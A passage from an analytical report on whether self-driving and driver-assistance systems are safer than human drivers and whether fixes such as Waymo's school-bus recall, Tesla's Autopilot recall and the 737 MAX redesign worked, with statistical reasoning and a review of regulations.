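Critics also question which human drivers autonomous cars are compared with. The average for all drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a car can beat that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. A report by the group Impact NYC compared Waymo with New York's for-hire vehicles and claimed that Waymo had fewer injury crashes but a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says the claim is wrong. Professional drivers would be a useful comparison, but Waymo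 says no public data cover their crashes and mileage well enough.

The largest gap in the evidence is on deaths. The human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about one in its 50 million miles in that study, so having none is weak evidence that it is safer. Over 271 million miles, the same rate would produce about six. A fleet half as deadly would have about three on average, but a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time by chance. Over a billion miles, the averages would be 22 and 11, and a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have 11 or fewer less than 1% of the time. This supports Philip Koopman, who told The New Republic that Waymo needs to drive a billion miles "before we know how fatalities turn out".

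*We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) takes the sceptical view further. It is right about deaths and about companies other than Waymo, but too cautious about Waymo's injury crashes. Two research groups using different methods found that Waymo's cars had far fewer of these than average human drivers in the same cities, and the known biases are probably too small to reverse that result.

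### A low crash rate with a recurring failure

A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose its cars have 1.3 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.1 for human drivers, and a single software error causes 0.1 of the 1.3. If the fleet drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's does, that error will cause about 20 crashes a year, even though the fleet's overall crash rate is less than a third of the human rate.

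Such failures become more visible as mileage grows. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that US vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 had 9.4 incidents per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. Their mileage more than tripled, so the number of incidents still rose by a factor of about 1.9. A newspaper could accurately report either the rise in incidents or the fall in the rate. The mileage for 2025 is an extrapolation, however, and the change in reporting rules that June may account for some of the fall.

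Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, wants the public to judge self-driving technology on data from millions of miles. In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, he warned against overreacting to "a single viral video". Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, relays the opposing argument that a drug company cannot excuse deaths in a trial by saying that cancer would have killed people anyway. He finds both arguments compelling.

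The average rate is the right evidence for deciding whether a city is better off with the cars, but not for deciding whether the company should fix a known fault. Waymo's overall record, however good, does not make it acceptable for its cars to keep passing stopped school buses.

### Human error or design error?

The dispute over averages is connected to an older one about whom to blame. People who stress human behaviour can point to the drunk driver in Philadelphia, the television programme in Tempe and the game on the driver's phone in Mountain View. They can also cite the robotaxi figures as evidence of what happens when a car no longer depends on a person's attention. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, made that link in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), where he noted that human drivers "can be impaired or drowsy".

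However, the robotaxi record supports removing the driver but doesn't support asking the driver to supervise. The NTSB cites a 2024 IIHS study that compared Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation to the same or similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. Partial automation did not reduce the crash rate. The study covered 2013 to 2019 models, so newer systems may perform differently.

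Those who stress design often start with the statistic that human drivers cause 94% of crashes. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former safety adviser to NHTSA, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that people misuse it. NHTSA described the driver's error as the last event in a chain and warned readers not to treat it as the cause. Poor lighting or bad road design may have come earlier in the chain.

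Cummings argues that automation moves human error into programming rather than eliminating it, because programmers make mistakes that go unnoticed until the car encounters a situation that exposes them. Her examples include a Pony.ai car that hit a sign in 2021 and a Cruise car that ran into a bus in 2023.

Those cases show that coding errors cause crashes, but not whether such errors cause more crashes than the human drivers the software replaces. As supporting evidence, she also wrote in 2023 that self-driving cars seemed to have about twice the human rate of rear-end collisions, but Teoh and colleagues later estimated that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven ones. The uncertainty in that estimate allows for no difference, but not for a doubling.

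The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish offers a different criticism. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system they had little control over fails. The person's blame protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her main examples are the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

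The idea fits the Xiaomi crash in Tongling, where the log shows that the driver was in control at impact but had been for only one to three seconds. It is less convincing for Rafaela Vasquez in Tempe because she could have watched the road, although it helps explain why she was prosecuted and Uber was not. People can also wrongly blame the machine, as appears to have happened in the first reports of the house crash in Katy, before data from the accelerator pedal emerged.

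A fatal crash may need both an inattentive driver and a system that fails to detect a stopped car, in which case correcting either would have prevented the death. It could be true that attentive drivers would have prevented 90% of a group of crashes and that better detection would have prevented 80% of the same group. The figures add up to more than 100% because many of the crashes could have been prevented either way. Much of the argument about responsibility disappears once people stop treating it as a fixed total to divide up. An engineer deciding what to change doesn't have to assign percentages, as the jury did in the Key Largo case.

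### Hindsight bias

Everyone who reviews a crash knows how it ended, and that makes the ending seem more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In a classic 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure historical conflict and told different groups different endings. Each group tended to rate the ending it had been given as more likely, even when he asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

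Readers can make the same mistake with the second-by-second tables in crash reports. If they know that Elaine Herzberg was crossing the road in Tempe, they can see a warning each time the software changed its label for her. A driver in San Antonio who looks at the navigation screen for 1.6 seconds seems reckless because a stopped Honda is ahead, but other drivers do the same thing every day and arrive safely. Unless the habit is dangerous enough to condemn in all of them, we judge this driver more harshly partly because of bad luck.

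Hindsight distorts judgements of designers as well. Boeing's 2004 decision about the faulty altimeters looks terrible after the crash near Amsterdam, but a fair reviewer would have to ask how many other technical reports looked equally worrying at the time and led to no accident.

Investigators can reduce the bias by setting out what each person could have known at each moment, and by testing how other people respond in similar situations when they don't know what is coming. In Volvo's test-track experiments, for example, 28% of drivers hit an object while looking straight at it, so a driver in a similar crash may not have been unusually careless.

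A review's criticism is harder to dismiss as hindsight bias when someone gave the same warning in writing before the crash. The NTSB had been calling for better records of automation since the Williston crash, and it repeated its concern in 2022, when NHTSA proposed changes to its rule on crash recorders. No such requirement was in force when the two Fords crashed in 2024. In 2026, the NTSB closed its earlier recommendations as "unacceptable action" and issued new ones.

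## Did the fixes made after these incidents work?

The simplest test of a fix is whether the same failure happens again. This requires knowing how often the failure happened before and after the fix, and whether the later cases had the same cause. This information is fairly easy to get for the 737 MAX but hard to get for the cars.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other "priority vehicles". In August 2025, it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do, and deployed it widely in mid-September. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car running this software could correctly stop for a school bus, then determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path while the red lights were still flashing.

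Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus. This was sensible because the car should now wait even if it wrongly predicts that it is blocking the bus. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, after every car had the update.

Waymo vehicles continued to pass school buses illegally after the software updates. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, dated 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that the updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the updates failed, because Waymo was still installing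 the software until 17 November. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* provides stronger evidence, listing violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, the first a day after the recall. The district's total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB later added an incident on 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

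The count therefore rose by five in the eight weeks after the letter. Schools were probably closed for about three of those weeks, which makes the rate about one per school week, down from 1.5. The improvement is modest, and with numbers this small it could be chance.

At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January, a remote assistant wrongly told the car that it was not facing a school bus with active signals. Some of the earlier violations may also have had other causes. The district's count began in August, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to the software error, none of them before 25 September. Waymo may well have fixed the error it found without fixing other causes of the same violation.

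### What NHTSA is now asking

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, called a "recall query", into whether a recall's remedy had worked on 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the recall update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

How badly this reflects on the update depends heavily on the period NHTSA counted. Suppose 40 of 100 incidents happened in the nine weeks before the update was complete, and 60 happened afterwards. If those 60 were spread over 35 school weeks, up to November 2026, the weekly rate fell from 4.4 to 1.7. If they all happened in the eight school weeks to the end of January, it rose to 7.5. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the real totals are confidential. Most of the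 publicly known violations in Austin happened before the update was complete, so NHTSA is presumably also counting incidents from other cities or from Waymo's own records.

Waymo replied that it has made "significant improvements" and has "received no citations since March". If that record is complete, it is encouraging. Had Austin kept ticketing the cars even once a month on average, five months of school without a ticket would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But a car is cited only if someone catches it. The first known case of the software error, on 22 September 2025, produced no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. Waymo's monitoring data are therefore a better measure of its progress than the citation count it quotes.

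In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, notes that none of the incidents involved a collision and says he is confident that the cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. By the district's count, people illegally pass Austin's stopped school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, so Waymo's share is tiny. But nobody outside the company can compare the rates without knowing how often each group encounters a stopped bus.

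The district's police make the opposite comparison. About 98% of people ticketed in the autumn term did not get a second ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning", Assistant Chief Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026). This isn't quite fair either, because most drivers seldom meet a stopped school bus, and few would get a second ticket in one term even if they had learned nothing. Pickford's complaint is stronger when applied to the fleet, because one good correction should reach every car.

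The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law, a remedy that did not depend on finding the cause. Waymo refused, believing its recent updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In early December, the district instead lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test, but further violations followed. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman accuses the company of putting operations ahead of safety.

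The critics have the better case on this point, at least for December and January, when Waymo's explanation did not account for everything. Waymo has accepted such a limit for another fault. In 2026, it recalled cars that might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, it tightened the weather limits on where and when the cars could drive while it developed a permanent remedy. Floods are rare, though, and school runs coincide with rush hour, so the same caution would have restricted service far more in Austin.

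### Uber's changes after Tempe

After one of its test vehicles killed Elaine Herzberg, Uber changed the parts of its system that had failed. The updated software kept an object's tracking history when the object's label changed, and it no longer waited one second before braking in an emergency. Uber also left Volvo's own emergency braking on during tests and put a second person back in each vehicle.

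The best evidence that the software changes worked is the replay of the crash data described earlier, in which the new version braked in time. The changes were tested much less on the road, since Uber resumed testing on a small scale in December 2018 and agreed to sell the division to Aurora two years later. There was no second death, but one would expect that in a smaller programme with or without the fixes, because one death in the first programme is too few to give a reliable rate.

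Dropping the one-second delay was safe only if the newer software also raised fewer false alarms, and Uber does not appear to have published its false-alarm figures.

### The 737 MAX redesign

US regulators let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. Boeing had changed MCAS in three ways. The system now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the sensors register a steep angle, instead of repeatedly. It can never move the stabiliser so far that a pilot cannot hold the nose up by pulling on the column.

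The first change alone would have kept MCAS off on Lion Air flight 610. The others matter if both sensors are wrong. Suppose each sensor gives a dangerously wrong reading once in 100,000 flight hours. If they fail independently, both will be wrong in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, a tenth of the usual limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. But both could be wrong more often than that, because one workshop can miscalibrate both sensors and a fault can last for days. In that case, the limit on the stabiliser still protects the aircraft, and the pilots no longer have to work out what is happening within seconds.

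Regulators also required Boeing to make the "AOA DISAGREE" message work on every MAX, and pilots had to practise MCAS failures in a simulator before flying the aircraft again. These changes help a crew recognise a bad sensor whether or not MCAS responds to it.

The record so far is good. The MAX had two MCAS crashes in less than two years, when airlines had fewer than 400 of the planes. A much larger fleet has since flown for about six years, and no investigation appears to have attributed another crash to MCAS. This record doesn't show how much the training contributed, because crews should rarely have needed it after the software changes. It also covers only MCAS. Changes to that function could not have prevented the January 2024 accident, in which a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts.

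### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's December 2023 recall addressed driver attention. NHTSA had investigated Autopilot and identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the system seemed to play a part. It closed the investigation after the recall, and on 25 April 2024 it opened a query, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), into whether the remedy was adequate.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists the five parts of the remedy.

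| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers did not realise that steering by hand had cancelled Autosteer but left the cruise control on | An optional setting that switches both off together |
| Drivers could use Autopilot away from motorways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs |
| Drivers stopped paying attention as soon as they switched it on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
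| Drivers kept ignoring warnings | A one-week suspension after repeated forced disengagements |
| Warnings were easy to miss | Larger text, placed higher on the screen in two models |

The third change would apply to a crash like the one in Delray Beach, where Autosteer had been on for less than ten seconds. None of the five changes affects what the car can detect, and the second still lets drivers use Autopilot on roads with cross traffic.

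In the first four and a half months, NHTSA found 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. In nine, the front of the car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. Six involved a loss of grip, and five followed an accidental steering override, the problem that the first change addressed. That change was a setting that was off by default in cars already on the road, and NHTSA found that a driver could change it while driving. When NHTSA's testers covered the cabin camera, they could not identify a difference in when the warnings began between the old and new software.

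Twenty crashes show that the remedy did not eliminate the problem, but they don't show whether it reduced it. To judge that, NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update, but the answer is not public. The comparison is also harder now because almost every car has the update. Tesla had installed it in 98.8% of the two million cars by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

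The query appears to still be open more than two and a half years after it began. Tesla reported a record 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, four of them fatal, according to figures collected in *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found further deaths in partly redacted federal records. These totals combine Autopilot with Full Self-Driving and do not adjust for miles driven, so they are weak evidence of whether the recall worked.

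### What the NTSB asked for in 2026

After the two Ford crashes, the NTSB (2026) sent six new recommendations to three recipients.

| Recipient | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for partial automation, including maximum speeds based on what the system can do |
| NHTSA | Require new Level 2 cars to notify their maker of reportable crashes |
| NHTSA | Require them to record driver alerts, system faults, and whether the automation was available and on |
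| NHTSA | Require driver monitoring that adds up short glances and can tell the road from a phone held in front of it |
| Ford | Make the same improvements to driver monitoring in new cars |
| Ford | In new cars, allow BlueCruise only with emergency braking on, and restrict speeding |

Better monitoring might have helped in both crashes. Requiring emergency braking to stay on would not have helped, because it was already on in both cars. None of the six recommendations is for Ford to make its cars detect stopped vehicles at motorway speed. The guideline on maximum speeds comes closest, because a limit of 60 mph, for example, would keep Ford's cruise control below the speed at which it stops responding to stationary vehicles.

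The NTSB asked for replies within 90 days, which ended in mid-July 2026. None of the three recipients appears to have published one.

Several of these requests revise earlier ones. The requests on crash data replace ones from 2017 that also covered mileage reports. The NTSB has closed those 2017 requests as "unacceptable action". It closed two 2020 requests for driver-monitoring standards as "acceptable action", although the United States still has no such requirement. It also repeated a 2022 call for new cars to detect drunk drivers and prevent or limit their driving, which is directly relevant to the Philadelphia crash. Congress had ordered a rule on impaired driving by November 2024, and NHTSA missed the deadline.

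The 2026 recommendations no longer ask companies to report the miles driven with automation on. Without that mileage, the public cannot tell whether a fix has lowered the crash rate.

### The US braking standard

In April 2024, NHTSA issued a standard requiring automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks. As issued, it gives most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. The industry's main trade group challenged it in court in January 2025, so the date and the requirements could change.

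The system must warn the driver and brake for a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to about 90 mph. In NHTSA's less demanding tests, a car must avoid touching a stopped vehicle from up to 50 mph without help from the driver, and from up to 62 mph if the driver brakes too gently. The tests with vehicles take place in daylight, while those with pedestrians also take place in the dark.

The Fords hit stopped cars at night, at about 72 and 75 mph. The standard therefore covers their situation, but a manufacturer could pass every test with a system that rarely recognised a stopped car at 70 mph in the dark. Still, at higher speeds, a system that stops reliably from 50 or 62 mph will probably detect obstacles sooner than the systems that met the older 25 mph test.

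The standard also includes two tests for false alarms, in which a car must drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking hard. It requires a warning light when the system detects a malfunction, such as a blocked sensor. The car in Philadelphia recorded no such fault, so the light would have stayed off.

### Rules in Europe and China

Since July 2026, every new car sold in the European Union has had to warn distracted drivers. At 50 km/h or more, the warning must come after the driver has looked at areas such as their lap or the lower dashboard for about three and a half seconds. This limit is stricter than Ford's five seconds, but it would not have caught the short, repeated glances of the driver in San Antonio. The European New Car Assessment Programme's voluntary ratings partly address this by rewarding systems that add up short glances. Its 2026 tests also give credit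 for detecting signs of impairment and for adjusting the car's assistance when the driver is inattentive.

United Nations rules on automated driving apply in Europe, Japan and many other countries, but not in the United States. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 automation. It requires cars to check that drivers are engaged and manufacturers to report safety-critical events after the cars go on sale. Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane-keeping on motorways. When a car using such a system requests a takeover, it must normally give the driver at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. That is far longer than the driver had in Tongling, but it does not help if the car never detects that the driver needs to take over.

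The UN's vehicle-regulation forum scheduled a June 2026 vote on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. The draft relies on monitoring cars in use and on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. This approach could cover failures that no standard test includes, but its success depends on how well regulators can challenge a company's argument.

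China responded quickly to the Xiaomi crash in Tongling, but it is too early to judge whether its measures have worked. In April 2025, its industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate their systems' abilities in advertising or use customers to test unfinished software. In September 2025, the ministry published a draft compulsory standard for Level 2 systems that would require track tests, road tests and driver monitoring. It proposed to apply the standard to new models from January 2027.

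### Removing one error or exposing unknown ones

Some of these fixes remove an error that investigators have already found. Others make it easier to notice errors that nobody has found yet.

| Removes a known error | Exposes unknown errors |
|---|---|
| MCAS compares two sensors | A message tells pilots that the sensors disagree |
| Uber's software keeps the tracking history | A second person watches the road and the operator |
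| Waymo's cars no longer move to clear the way for a stopped school bus | Cameras on school buses record every car that passes |

The evidence that fixes removed known errors is strongest where engineers could write down the faulty rule, as with MCAS, because they could test the new version with the same false reading and check that it behaved differently. But correcting one rule can leave other causes of the same failure in place. In the school-bus recall, Waymo corrected the rule it had identified, but two months later a wrong answer from a person led to the same violation.

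There is also good evidence that broad improvements in detection prevent crashes. PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US government, estimated in 2025 that automatic emergency braking prevents about half of crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. This estimate is an average over all such crashes, most of which are unlike the ones on Interstates 10 and 95.

How strong the evidence is that exposing unknown errors helps depends on who has to notice them, and it is weakest when the driver must notice them within seconds. Wang and colleagues tested displays that made drivers feel more aware but had no clear effect on whether they took over. Researchers have tested most runtime monitors only on recordings or in simulators.

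Exposing failures has worked better when it gives engineers and regulators weeks to respond. Waymo's monitoring found the first case of its software error in September 2025, and the company had a correction ready by early November. The cameras that the district installed on Austin's buses in 2024 to catch human drivers then made it hard to claim that the problem was over. Similarly, most of the 20 crashes that led NHTSA to question Tesla's Autopilot remedy came from reports under the agency's reporting order.

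Such records do not prevent incidents by themselves. NHTSA had records of the 20 Autopilot crashes by April 2024 but has still not announced whether the remedy was adequate.
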